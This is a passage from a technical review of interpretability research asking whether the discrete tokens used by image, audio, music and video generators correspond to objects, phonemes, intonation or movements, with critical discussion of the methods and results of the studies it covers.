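The code with the highest yᵢ goes into the grid, and the noise ensures that each code is chosen with exactly its probability pᵢ. The temperature τ controls how close the values come to a choice of a single code. On the backward pass, the search uses the gradient of the smooth values yᵢ, which is the same straight-through device that trains the tokenizer itself. It adjusts P to minimise

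L(P) = −f_y(E) + α‖E‖²,

where the second term discourages large vectors. A mask M sets the update to zero outside a chosen region, so the other tokens stay as they were. The explanation is the most probable code at each position inside the region.

Yang and colleagues also used the same procedure to edit pictures. They applied it only to the tokens on a bird's head and chose another species as the target. In their examples, the beak gradually changes shape and colour while the rest of the picture stays much the same.

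In a larger test, they paired up ten kinds of bird, such as goldfinches with water ouzels, and tried to turn each into its partner. They changed 16 of the 256 tokens in 50 pictures of each kind, always in the same 4 by 4 region, and gave the edited pictures to the four standard classifiers. With ResNet18, the average probability of the original species fell from 0.80 to 0.51 and that of the target rose from 0.02 to 0.18, so the original was still more probable on average. An alternative method, which optimised the vectors freely and then replaced each with the nearest code, raised the target's probability only to about 0.14.

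Patterns optimised to activate a network strongly should be interpreted with caution. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) studied pictures created by maximising the response of one unit in an image classifier. In ordinary networks, these pictures activated largely different units from natural images. Geirhos and colleagues also altered a network so that the method produced any picture they chose, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

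CORTEX's search is less prone to this problem because it can only pick real codes and leaves most of the image unchanged. The four classifiers used to evaluate the edits weren't used in the search, so the changes can't merely exploit a quirk of one network. But the loss has no term for how likely the generator's prior is to produce the chosen tokens, so the search may find a combination that makes a convincing goldfinch but that the generator never uses.

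The combination of codes found for a bird may also be one of many. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) reports that a search can find substantially different token sequences that reconstruct an image about equally well. Yang and colleagues don't say whether repeated searches for the same bird return the same codes.

### What a classifier can read and what a model uses

Both halves of CORTEX rely on a classifier trained separately from the generator. Interpretability researchers call this a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes detect correlations and can succeed on information that has no effect on a model's output. It recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening on the model.

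Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid and examined the vectors it computes for each patch. These vectors are continuous and don't come from a codebook. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a single patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's vector with one from another picture no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet the same replacement could change the answer from one to two.

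The mismatch can differ between models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon with BAGEL, another model that handles both text and images. Probes were informative in both models, but intervening along a single direction worked only in Chameleon. In the part of BAGEL that interprets images, even removing several directions at once had no spatially selective effect.

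None of these experiments tested CORTEX, but they show why its classifier's success doesn't show how a generator makes a picture. A more direct test would intervene on the generator, for example by blocking the prior from using the codes on the goldfinch list and checking whether it can still produce goldfinches. Yang and colleagues' bird edits change tokens but bypass the prior, so they test only what the decoder does with the codes.

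### Groups of codes that cover the same objects

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Image Tokens Matter*, intervened on groups of codes, though in models that were describing pictures rather than generating them. Such models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture. Wang and colleagues suspected that codes which often occur together cause these errors. For example, the codes for a table might evoke those for a chair.

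They grouped the codes using photographs with an outline around every object and background area. Two codes counted as related if they often occurred close together or inside the same outline. A neural network turned the strongest 10% of these links into a vector for each code, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into groups. Because the outlines show which object each patch belongs to, the method avoids the whole-image labels that undermined Chan and colleagues' purity scores.

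For each of 1,000 pictures, Wang and colleagues found the group of codes that supplied the most tokens and compared its codes with the objects that the model Janus-Pro had wrongly mentioned. The codes in the group that did not occur in the picture predicted these mistakes best. The objects that these absent codes most often cover in other photographs included the wrongly mentioned object 5 to 10 percentage points more often than the objects most often covered by the codes that were present.

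The researchers then tried to remove the influence of the absent codes. Let gᵢ be the model's internal vector for a token in the picture and gₐ the vector for an absent code. At one layer of the model, they replaced

gᵢ with gᵢ − γ cos(gᵢ, gₐ) gₐ,

which subtracts more of gₐ the more similar the two vectors are. On a standard test, the sentence-level rate of imagined objects fell from 46% to 39% in Chameleon, from 24% to 17% in a model called Emu3, and from 19% to 10% in Janus-Pro. Groups formed only from the similarity of the codebook vectors did less well, at 44%, 21% and 18%. How codes are used therefore seems to reveal more about objects than where they lie in the codebook.

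This is better causal evidence than CORTEX offers, but the claim is looser because Wang and colleagues don't name the groups, and a group may mix objects that merely appear together, such as tables and chairs. The Janus-Pro result is also weaker evidence about discrete codes than the other two results, because Janus-Pro combines a discrete image encoder with a continuous one.

### Finding the concept in the generator instead

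In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) intervened on generators that first produce a tiny, coarse grid of tokens and then add corrections at larger and larger scales. They used their method, LoCo, to look for the network layer, scale and position at which a concept's name has the most influence, rather than for codes that stand for the concept.

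Take the prompt "The Batman walking in a snowy forest". At each position p, the network mixes information from the words of the prompt, giving word j a weight aₚⱼ and adding its vector vⱼ in that proportion. LoCo scores the position by the size of the contribution from the concept's words alone:

score(p) = ‖Σⱼ aₚⱼ vⱼ‖, summed over the words "The Batman".

The method averages the scores over many prompts and selects the top 5% of combinations of layer, scale and position. To test whether these combinations matter, Jiang and colleagues replaced the original prompt with a neutral one, "a person walking in a snowy forest", only at those places.

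On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce nudity or violence, the swap cut detections of nudity in the image generator Infinity's output from 211 to 55 and of violence from 1,282 to 251. The selected places clearly affect whether the concept appears, but they also affect other content. On ordinary captions, the swap for nudity raised FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 29 to 52.

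About 95% of the signal for the targeted concepts came in the first two of ten scales, before the model generated any fine detail. Most of a picture's tokens belong to later scales, so a count of codes over the whole picture would give little weight to the first two. Jiang and colleagues did not record which codes the model used at those two scales, so a few of them could still stand for the concept.

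## Do audio tokens stand for speech sounds, intonation or musical properties?

Speech tokens match nameable concepts more closely than image tokens do, at least when the concept is a phoneme. The match depends heavily on where the tokens come from. "Acoustic" tokens come from codecs such as SoundStream and EnCodec, which are tokenizers trained to compress sound and rebuild it. "Semantic" tokens come from models such as HuBERT that learn about speech without transcripts, usually by predicting hidden stretches of a recording. Researchers cluster HuBERT's internal vectors and use the cluster number at each moment as a token, called a HuBERT unit.

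The name "semantic" is misleading. A semantic token typically covers 20 to 40 milliseconds, about half the length of an average phoneme or less, so it can hardly carry the meaning of a word. Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, consider "phonological" more accurate. Saloev and colleagues likewise explain that "semantic" refers to features that stay stable when the acoustics vary, not strictly to word meaning.

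### AudioLM and the two kinds of token

The split between semantic and acoustic tokens became influential through *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022), a system that continues a recording of speech or piano music. AudioLM gets its semantic tokens by sorting vectors from w2v-BERT, a model similar to HuBERT, into 1,024 clusters, which gives 25 tokens per second. Its acoustic tokens come from a SoundStream codec with 12 codebooks, which produces 600 tokens per second. One transformer generates the semantic tokens for the whole clip. A second adds acoustic tokens from the four coarsest codebooks, and a third fills in the other eight.

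Borsos and colleagues compared semantic and acoustic tokens on phonetic discrimination. The test uses two recordings of a sound sequence such as "bit" and one of "bet", and measures how often one "bit" lies closer to the "bet" than to the other "bit". When the recordings came from different speakers, the error rate was 7.6% for semantic tokens and 28.7% for acoustic tokens, although the acoustic tokens used eight times as many bits. Acoustic tokens did better on sound quality. Speech rebuilt from them got a computed quality score of 3.3, compared with 1.1 for speech rebuilt from semantic tokens. More bits barely helped the semantic tokens, which reached 1.4 at a bitrate where the acoustic tokens reached 3.9.

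Borsos and colleagues tested what the semantic tokens control by keeping those of a recording and having the model generate new acoustic tokens. A speech recogniser got 6.0% of the words wrong in the new versions, compared with 2.5% in the originals. But a classifier choosing among 291 speakers recognised the original speaker only 3.2% of the time, compared with 100% when SoundStream encoded and decoded the recording. The semantic tokens therefore determine the words but carry little information about the speaker's voice. They may also determine much of the intonation, since rhythm and pitch movement varied only slightly between versions, but the researchers judged this by ear.

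Acoustic tokens still contain the words. When SoundStream rebuilt speech from acoustic tokens alone, the recogniser got only 2.6% of the words wrong. But the words are hard for a model to learn from these tokens. A transformer trained only on them continued recordings in the right voice but often babbled.

The transformer trained on semantic tokens learned something about words and grammar. It assigned a higher probability to a real word than to a similar invented one, such as "brick" over "blick", 84% of the time when the real word occurred in a standard speech collection. It assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one 65% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on either test. The transformer learned this from the order of the tokens, so it doesn't give any single token a meaning.

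### Putting phonetic information into a codec

AudioLM needs two separate models to make its tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SpeechTokenizer*, built a single codec whose first codebook behaves like a set of semantic tokens and whose other seven add the remaining detail. They did this by distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. Their codec uses RVQ, and while it learns to rebuild speech, an extra loss pulls the output of its first codebook towards HuBERT's features:

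L = −(1/D) Σ_d log σ(cos(AQ₁⁽ᵈ⁾, S⁽ᵈ⁾)).

Here S⁽ᵈ⁾ is the sequence of values that HuBERT's feature d takes over the whole clip, and AQ₁⁽ᵈ⁾ is the corresponding sequence, computed by applying a learned matrix A to the first codebook's output. The cosine measures how similar the two sequences are, σ maps that similarity to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss averages over all D features. The training uses no phoneme labels.

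The table compares results for EnCodec tokens and HuBERT units. The second column gives the word error rate of a small recogniser that takes the tokens as input. The third gives the error rate of a large recogniser run on speech rebuilt from the tokens. Speaker similarity measures how closely the rebuilt voice matches the original.

| Tokens | Word errors, reading tokens | Word errors, rebuilt speech | Speaker similarity |
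|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT units | 9.9% | 16.3% | 0.77 |
| EnCodec, first codebook | 61.5% | 38.3% | 0.92 |
| EnCodec, all eight | 30.9% | 5.1% | 0.98 |
| SpeechTokenizer, first codebook | 12.7% | 14.2% | 0.73 |
| SpeechTokenizer, all eight | 13.1% | 5.3% | 0.97 |

EnCodec's eight codebooks preserve nearly all the words, but the small recogniser gets almost a third of them wrong when given the tokens. Distillation lowers the error rate to 13%. It also removes most of the speaker's voice from the first codebook, since a similarity of 0.73 is slightly below what HuBERT units score without any information about the speaker. When Zhang and colleagues trained the first codebook to predict HuBERT's discrete units instead of its continuous features, the recogniser's error rate rose to 34%.

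To test whether the codebooks separate words from voice, they combined one speaker's first-codebook tokens with later-codebook tokens from another speaker saying something else. If the first codebook held all the words and the later ones only the voice, the second speaker's voice would say the first speaker's sentence.

| Codebooks taken from the other speaker | Word errors | Similarity to the other speaker |
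|---|---|---|
| Second | 2.6% | 0.72 |
| Second to fourth | 11.7% | 0.80 |
| Second to eighth | 35.4% | 0.82 |

Zhang and colleagues consider the separation successful because replacing the second to fourth codebooks changes the voice while keeping most of the words. But the last row shows that more than a third of the words are wrong when all the later codebooks come from the other recording, so nobody can swap the voice freely without changing the words. The later codebooks may contain speech sounds of their own, or their tokens may fit badly with the new first code because each one corrects an error left by a different first code.

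### How closely Mimi's codes match phonemes

Mimi, the codec of the conversational system Moshi, takes its phonetic information from WavLM, another model trained on masked speech. According to *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue systems, Mimi's developers changed SpeechTokenizer's design because distillation made the first codebook better at distinguishing speech sounds but harmed the sound quality. This was presumably because the later codebooks could encode only what the first one left over. Mimi therefore quantises the encoder's output twice, in parallel. One codebook, trained to imitate WavLM, approximates the output directly, while a separate chain of seven acoustic codebooks approximates it by RVQ. Each codebook has 2,048 codes and supplies one token every 80 milliseconds.

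The PNMI of 0.84 reported earlier for Mimi's first codebook comes from recordings of two sentences in TIMIT, a collection of read American English. Saloev and colleagues kept only recordings of the most common length, which left 58 speakers for one sentence and 55 for the other. They used an alignment program to mark the start and end of each phoneme, then labeled each token with the phoneme that filled most of its 80 milliseconds.

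On average, knowing the code left about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the phoneme, and a code's most common phoneme accounted for 89% of its uses. Knowing the phoneme left about 2.6 bits of uncertainty about the code, equivalent to a choice among six equally common codes. A phoneme's most common code accounted for 39% of its occurrences.

The 0.3-bit figure probably makes the codes look more consistent than they are. A PNMI of 0.84 means that knowing the code leaves 16% of the uncertainty about the phoneme. With about 25 phonemes in the sample, the total uncertainty is probably a little over 4 bits, so about 0.7 bits should remain for a typical token. An average of 0.3 bits would make sense if it counts rare codes as much as common ones, because a code used only once or twice often has no uncertainty by chance.

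The larger problem is that every speaker reads the same words. Even a useless tokenizer that just numbered the 80-millisecond frames of the first sentence from 1 to 42 would get a fairly high PNMI, because the recordings are equally long and frame 20 would fall on roughly the same phoneme for many speakers. A comparison with shuffled tokens would not reveal this, because shuffling also breaks the link between token and position. Mimi's codes are not just frame numbers, since at a given position the speakers' tokens vary as much as a choice among 14 equally common codes in the first sentence and 20 in the second. But a code could still stand for a particular sound in a particular word, and in this sample it would look like a code for the phoneme.

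The codes for a phoneme depend heavily on its context. For each of the 15 phonemes that occur in both of the TIMIT sentences, Saloev and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much its codes differed between them. The divergence is 0 if the codes occur in the same proportions and 0.69 if the sentences share no codes for that phoneme. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.14 when the researchers mixed the tokens of both sentences at random. Several phonemes, including g and s, reached the maximum. For example, g occurs only in "greasy" and "rag", and the two words share no Mimi code for it.

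Saloev and colleagues conclude that the codes represent allophones, the forms that a phoneme takes in different surroundings. That fits the data, but an 80-millisecond token often includes part of a neighbouring sound, so a code may stand for a combination of sounds. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* compared 52,749 tokens from all of TIMIT's sentences with the output of a phone recogniser. About 36% of the tokens covered more than one phone. A classifier using the codes from all eight codebooks identified the phone 68% of the time, and one using only the first codebook did worse. The two studies used different labels and scores, but the drop from 89% suggests that the two-sentence sample overstates how well Mimi's codes match speech sounds.

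Finding disjoint sets of codes for the same phoneme in different sentences shows that the phoneme is spread over many codes. It doesn't show that any one code stands for different phonemes in different sentences. Testing that would require labeling each code with a phoneme using one set of sentences, then checking the labels on another set. Saloev and colleagues don't report such a test.

Saloev and colleagues compare Mimi's PNMI score of 0.84 with scores of 0.71 for SpeechTokenizer's first codebook, 0.43 for HuBERT units and 0.28 for EnCodec's first codebook. Those three scores come from Zhang and colleagues, who used TIMIT's full training set, where each phoneme occurs in far more contexts. Mimi may therefore score higher because its sample was easier, and Saloev and colleagues call the comparison only indicative. The gap between SpeechTokenizer and EnCodec is more trustworthy because both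 were scored on the same recordings. It supports the view that distillation makes codes more phonetic.

Mimi's seven acoustic codebooks scored between 0.56 and 0.67. Saloev and colleagues infer that all seven carry phonetic information, but they report a shuffled baseline only for the first codebook. The first sentence has 58 × 42 = 2,436 tokens. If an acoustic codebook used 800 codes for them, each code would occur about three times. The uncertainty about the phoneme given a code that occurs three times is at most log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, so even random codes would score about 0.6. The figure of 800 is assumed, but it is modest, since six of the seven codebooks use more than 1,600 codes across the whole of TIMIT. Those six also scored higher on the second sentence, which has fewer tokens, as would be expected by chance.

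Code frequencies give another reason to doubt that the first codebook is a list of phonemes. English has around 40 phonemes, so identifying one takes at most about 5.3 bits. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* measured 10.2 bits per token in Mimi's first codebook, after merging repeated tokens. The extra bits must record something else, such as neighbouring sounds, the speaker or the recording conditions.

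The same study compared 13 codecs and found that Mimi and SpeechTokenizer come closest to Zipf's law, though it counted pairs of tokens for Mimi and triples for SpeechTokenizer. As with image tokens, a close fit is weak evidence about meaning, and the noise tests are more informative. White noise as loud as the speech cut SpeechTokenizer's entropy from 9.3 bits to 5.2 and Mimi's from 10.2 to 7.5, although the speakers were saying the same things. Everyday noise from places such as cafeterias and buses had less effect, lowering SpeechTokenizer's entropy by 1.5 bits and Mimi's by 0.3. A token that stood for a phoneme under all conditions would keep its frequency, but white noise this loud also hides some of the speech.

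### Replacing Mimi's tokens

If the first codebook controls the speech sounds, overwriting its tokens should garble the words. Saloev and colleagues tried this on eight sentences by a single speaker and measured the damage with a speech recogniser.

| Version of the recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.194 |
| Encoded and decoded by Mimi | 0.493 |
| One first-codebook token replaced | 0.493 |
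| All first-codebook tokens replaced by one code | 0.701 |

Replacing a single token did not change the error rate, but the test could easily have missed a small effect. Mimi alone had already raised the error rate to almost half, and changing one sound in a word the recogniser had already got wrong adds no error. Saloev and colleagues attribute the high error rate before replacement to a mismatch between TIMIT's recordings and Mimi's training data.

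Replacing every token from the first codebook with the same code raised the word error rate by 21 percentage points. This quantifies the effect in the experiment described earlier, in which speech with an overwritten first codebook sounded much like the original. The codebook affects the words, but many remain recognizable without it. Eight TIMIT sentences contain only about 70 words, so the increase is about 15 more errors, all in one person's speech.

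Mimi's parallel design may explain why words survive. The acoustic codebooks approximate the encoder's full output on their own instead of correcting the first codebook, so nothing makes them leave out phonetic information. The codebooks also depend on one another. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* reports that changing several at once produced noise and unintelligible words.

### Intonation and the speaker's voice

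In English, the melody at the end of a phrase can turn "Her name is Marilyn" from a statement into a question. Vigneaux and Cole tested whether Mimi's encoding preserves such melodies. They used 4,656 recordings of short sentences, each with one of eight melodies on the last word. The eight melodies combine high and low tones in three places. Earlier experiments had shown that English speakers reliably distinguish five groups among them.

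For each recording, they took a weighted average of Mimi's vectors over the last word and trained a linear classifier to identify the tune. It was right 31% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. For the five groups, accuracy was 45%, compared with 25% for always choosing the largest group. Accuracy was 74% to 89% for distinguishing two classes of tune, such as rising and falling. A nonlinear classifier did 24% better on the five groups but remained far below human performance.

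The best scores come from the continuous vectors before quantisation. These scores also use an average over a whole word, so they don't show that any one code means "rising". Averaging discards much of the order of the pitches, so a classifier that read the tokens in sequence might do better.

On all five tasks, the first acoustic codebook predicted the tune better than the supposedly semantic codebook did. Vigneaux and Cole point out that a tune conveys part of a speaker's meaning, so a semantic codebook should encode it. They attribute the gap to WavLM, whose developers never tested it on a task that requires inferring meaning from intonation.

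*Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* tested this with 1,029 versions of one sentence, "He arrived on time". Software changed the pitch of the last syllable in steps of 10 hertz and its length in steps of 10 milliseconds. A classifier given the tokens from all eight codebooks identified the exact length 92% of the time but the exact pitch only 15.5% of the time. The high score for length is less impressive because a longer syllable takes up more tokens. The pitch score understates how well the classifier did, since there were about 40 possible pitches and a guess that was 10 hertz off counted as wrong.

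Some codes seem to track the speaker's voice. In the first acoustic codebook, 265 of the 858 codes used in TIMIT (31%) occurred only with men or only with women, compared with 9% in the first codebook. Rare codes will sometimes occur with only one gender by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the first acoustic codebook used the fewest codes and so had the most uses per code. The study did not test whether replacing these codes changes the voice.

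### Attributes carried by the whole sequence

*Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (Sadok, Hauret and Bavu, 2025) compared what can be learned from a single code and from a sequence of codes. It first counted how often each code in four codecs coincided with each of 100 HuBERT units. The codes in SpeechTokenizer's first codebook matched particular units well, as expected, because that codebook was distilled from HuBERT. In BigCodec, which has one large codebook and was not distilled from HuBERT, a code's most common unit accounted for only 8% of its uses on average. Mimi's acoustic codebooks were also clearly associated with HuBERT units. This is better evidence that those codebooks carry phonetic information than the PNMI scores are, because the test set contains several hours of speech and each code occurs many times.

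Two-dimensional maps of SpeechTokenizer's codebook vectors showed hardly any grouping by speaker in the first codebook, strong grouping in the fourth and looser grouping in the eighth. Grouping by pitch was much harder to see. Among the codes associated with one vowel, the only visible pattern was a small group of high-pitched codes in the second codebook.

Sadok and colleagues then trained a transformer, AnCoGen-Codec, to translate between codec tokens and four attributes: the speech content in HuBERT units, the pitch over time, the loudness and the speaker's identity. They hid parts of both the token and attribute sequences during training and had the model fill in the gaps, so it can predict either sequence from the other.

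The transformer identified the correct HuBERT unit 74% of the time from BigCodec's tokens, although single codes had been nearly useless. It did so 82% of the time from SpeechTokenizer's tokens, about the same as from a detailed spectrogram. The transformer also estimated pitch fairly well from both codecs, with average errors of 7.0 and 6.5, compared with 4.6 from the spectrogram. The tokens therefore contain information about both HuBERT units and pitch, but a model has to combine many tokens to extract it.

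The translation also allows editing. To change a voice, the transformer converts the tokens into attributes, replaces the speaker's identity and generates new tokens. Similarity to the target speaker was 0.74 with SpeechTokenizer, 0.72 with a version that works from spectrograms and 0.68 with BigCodec. The user controls a readable attribute, but the transformer rewrites the tokens as a whole, so the experiment doesn't identify any code that a user could change by hand to get the new voice. Sadok and colleagues conclude that content, pitch and identity are entangled in the codes, even in codecs designed to separate them.

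### Music

Much less is known about music. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) divides most current generators into those that predict codec tokens and those that work with continuous vectors. Only the first group has tokens to interpret. Nobody seems to have published a test like the one for Mimi for music audio, in which every token would be labelled with the notes, instruments or beats it covers.

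Music generators also use two kinds of token. *MusicLM* (2023), which generates music from text, uses 25 semantic tokens from w2v-BERT and 600 acoustic tokens from SoundStream for each second of audio. Borsos and colleagues had already tried the combination on piano recordings. Ten listeners compared 15 pairs of continuations and preferred the version with semantic tokens in 83% of comparisons. The researchers noticed that its melody and timing were more consistent. The semantic tokens evidently help a model plan a piece, but the experiment doesn't show whether any code stands for a chord, a rhythm or a phrase.

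Developers often describe what their codebooks contain without measuring it. In *Shao*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a codec with 64 codebooks. They write that the early codebooks hold the broad content, while the deeper ones add timbre, harmonic detail and the sharp onsets of notes. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) warns that a codec trained only for reconstruction may use much of its capacity for timbre, onsets and local variation in the spectrum. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither paper reports a test linking codes to these properties.

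Shao offers indirect evidence about singing. The model generates tokens from the first two codebooks for a whole song, then adds those from the other 62. Its vocals often failed to follow the lyrics until Liu and colleagues added a training task in which the model predicts the first codebook's tokens one by one from the lyrics. The vocals then became intelligible and followed the words. The first codebook must therefore carry enough information about the singing for a model to connect it with text, even without distillation from a speech model. It is still unknown which codes correspond to which sounds.

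The most detailed study of musical codes, *MuseTok* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025), uses written notes instead of sound, so timbre and recording conditions can't affect the codes. *MuseTok* encodes each bar of mostly piano music with RVQ. The version analysed had eight codebooks of 1,024 codes and was trained only to reproduce the notes. In every codebook, the 50 most common codes were largely different for single melodies, hymn-like chorales and denser piano music. Time signature made almost no difference to the codes in the first codebook, but its effect grew in the deeper ones.

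Huang and colleagues tested for pitch by transposing pieces up or down by as many as six semitones and comparing the codebook vectors before and after. The cosine similarity stayed above 70% in the first codebook but fell further in deeper ones. They infer that the early codebooks mainly describe rhythm and the shape of the melody, which transposition preserves, and that the deeper ones add the actual pitches. However, they say that these attributes are not fully separate.

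Huang and colleagues' claim that the codes also capture musical intervals is weaker. Similarity was highest for shifts of four semitones, followed by five and three, and lowest for six. They link this to how common these intervals are in music. A simpler possible explanation is that the codes merely record which notes occur in a bar, which could produce much the same pattern. If notes an octave apart count as the same, a major or minor chord moved by three, four or five semitones still shares a note with the original, while one moved by one, two or six shares none.

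## Do tokens in video and world models stand for objects or movements?

Some tokens in video generators describe what a frame contains, as image tokens do. Others, called latent actions, describe the change from one frame to the next, such as an arm moving left. Both kinds occur in world models, which learn to predict what an environment will look like next so that a program can try out actions in the prediction instead of in reality.

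Researchers have checked each code in only one game, and few of the codes that describe frames there stood for objects. Latent actions transfer movements from one scene to another, but the clearest demonstrations come from systems without a codebook. There is much less evidence that a discrete code always stands for the same movement.

### Codes in a game world

Games should be an easy case because they build every scene from a small set of objects. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) studies the world model IRIS in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS has a VQ tokenizer with 512 codes and a transformer that predicts the tokens of the next frame.

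To find out what each code responded to, they used Grad-CAM, which follows a network's gradients to mark the parts of an image that matter most to a chosen component. They masked all the other codes in a frame, which gave each code its own heatmap. They then cut a rectangle out of the frame around each large area of high activation. ResNet50, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, turned every crop into a vector vᵢ. The consistency of a code with n crops is the average similarity between these vectors and their mean v̄:

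consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, v̄).

For most codes, the crops scored barely higher than randomly chosen ones. A few codes seemed to track things such as grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory. The researchers show two others with several similar crops but no single subject. Of the ten most consistent codes with enough crops to compare, only a handful had crops that formed tight clusters. Some had more than one cluster, which suggests that those codes have several meanings.

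Even the successful codes may stand for places on the screen rather than for what appears there. A code's heatmaps tended to fall on the same part of the screen, and Crafter always shows the inventory numbers in the same place, so the inventory code may stand for that place.

The method could also have missed meaningful codes. Eaton and colleagues dropped the roughly 90% of heatmaps that were empty, which left 205,231 from 477 codes. Grad-CAM normally keeps only positive influence, so a code with an empty heatmap may still have had an effect, and the remaining heatmaps may not be typical. ResNet50 is also a questionable way to compare crops from a simple game. If it rates all of Crafter's blocky textures as similar, random crops will score highly and no code could score much higher.

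As with purity, rare codes can score highly by chance. The comparison of ten codes avoids this because each had at least 500 crops.

A frame's tokens can contain information about objects even if no single code does. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained linear probes on IRIS, which uses 16 tokens per frame in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, a probe on the tokenizer explained 83% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, and probes on the transformer's layers reached only 85%. A linear probe on the raw pixels failed completely. Probes on IRIS also recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but the raw-pixel probe did too, so those two results are weak evidence about the tokens.

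Zhang also replaced tokens one position at a time. In Breakout, replacing the token for the area with the score and bricks changed about half of the transformer's predictions for the next tokens. The effect of a replacement correlated moderately with the token's distance from the ball in Breakout (0.56) but hardly at all in Pong (0.13). Because these tests concern positions on the screen, they don't show whether one code represents the ball wherever it appears.

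Tokens are even less likely to have a fixed meaning in a later version of IRIS, described in *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024). Its tokenizer also receives the earlier frames and actions, so the tokens need to record only information that those don't already contain. The same token could therefore describe different objects after different histories. Four tokens per frame are enough for good reconstructions, whereas the original IRIS reconstructs difficult frames poorly with 16.

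### General video tokenizers

Nobody seems to have published a similar code-by-code test for the tokenizer of a general video generator. Designers do try to control which tokens carry which information. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), VideoFlexTok puts meaning and motion in its early tokens and detail in the later ones, and HiTVideo puts meaning and detail in different layers. These descriptions apply to whole positions or layers, so they don't show what any individual code stands for.

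The closest test used V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that doesn't generate anything. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes a codebook of eight codes trained on the encoder's output and applied to videos of five categories of action. Videos in all five categories mostly received the same code, although the proportions of the eight codes differed between categories by a statistically significant amount. The paper argues that different actions should look similar to a model that has learned the physics they share. That may be true of the encoder, but the most common code reveals very little about which action is taking place.

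### How a model learns latent actions

Online video shows countless people and machines moving, but it rarely comes with a record of the commands that produced the movement. A latent action model tries to infer a substitute for the missing commands. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, describe the discrete version in three steps:

c = E(oₜ, oₜ₊δ),

z = VQ(c),

ôₜ₊δ = D(oₜ, e(z)).

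The encoder E is an inverse-dynamics model, which compares a frame oₜ with a later frame oₜ₊δ and infers an action that could have caused the change. The quantiser replaces the encoder's output c with one or more codes z. The decoder D, or forward model, reconstructs the later frame from the first frame and the codebook vectors e(z). Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the real frame.

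Since the decoder already has the first frame, z needs to describe only what changed. A small codebook prevents the encoder from copying the whole later frame into z. Four tokens from a codebook of 16 codes allow only 16⁴ = 65,536 messages, far too few to specify a picture.

But the loss doesn't require the change to be an action. A shaking camera or a passer-by also alters the next frame. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Video to Control*, a survey of robot learning, that latent actions may mix changes the agent controls with changes it doesn't.

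*Genie* (2024), an influential early example, learns from video alone and generates a world that a user can steer by choosing a latent action at each frame. It uses discrete tokens of both kinds, one set for frames and one for actions. The training videos have no action labels, so a user has to try each action to find out what it does. The paper describes the latent actions learned from robot videos as consistent.

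Many newer systems represent actions as continuous vectors, without a codebook. Others use a codebook only part of the time. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot controller to predict vectors from a codebook, but when the robot is running, the controller uses its predictions without rounding them to the nearest code. The vectors that guide the robot may therefore lie between codes, and a list of the codes' meanings would not fully describe them.

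### Moving a latent action to another video

If a latent action stands for a movement, it should produce that movement when applied to a different video. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LAPT-Scale* with a model trained on 23,300 hours of first-person video. Each of its latent actions consists of 32 continuous numbers that represent the change between frames.

For each of three pairs of videos, researchers kept the frames of one video but replaced its latent action with one from the other. The predicted hand and object movements changed direction, while the scene stayed largely the same. The researchers also grouped 50,000 short clips by their latent actions, and the groups they show contain similar movements in different places and with different objects. Both results are selected examples, without a score.

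Other continuous systems give similar results. In *CLAW* (2026), a robot arm starts from a different frame but follows the path from a source video, while the objects move differently because they started in other places. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) reports transfers from a human to a robot, and also blends the latent action of a still clip with that of a moving one. The arm travels further as the moving clip contributes more. Codes in a codebook can't be blended this way, because there is no code halfway between code 12 and code 13.

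The latent actions in *WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) are also continuous. The researchers call them tokens, but each is a vector of 1,024 numbers that isn't drawn from a codebook, and 32 of them describe the changes over a short clip. Searching for similar latent actions found similar manipulations with other objects and backgrounds, although again only in selected examples.

The numerical test used 240 clips of a simulated robot, ten for each of 24 tasks. It kept the current frame, swapped in latent actions from another clip and measured how badly the model then predicted what really happened next.

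| Latent actions given to the model | Prediction loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| The clip's own | 0.139 | – |
| From another attempt at the same task | 0.404 | 190% |
| From a different task | 0.484 | 248% |
| All zeros | 0.391 | 181% |

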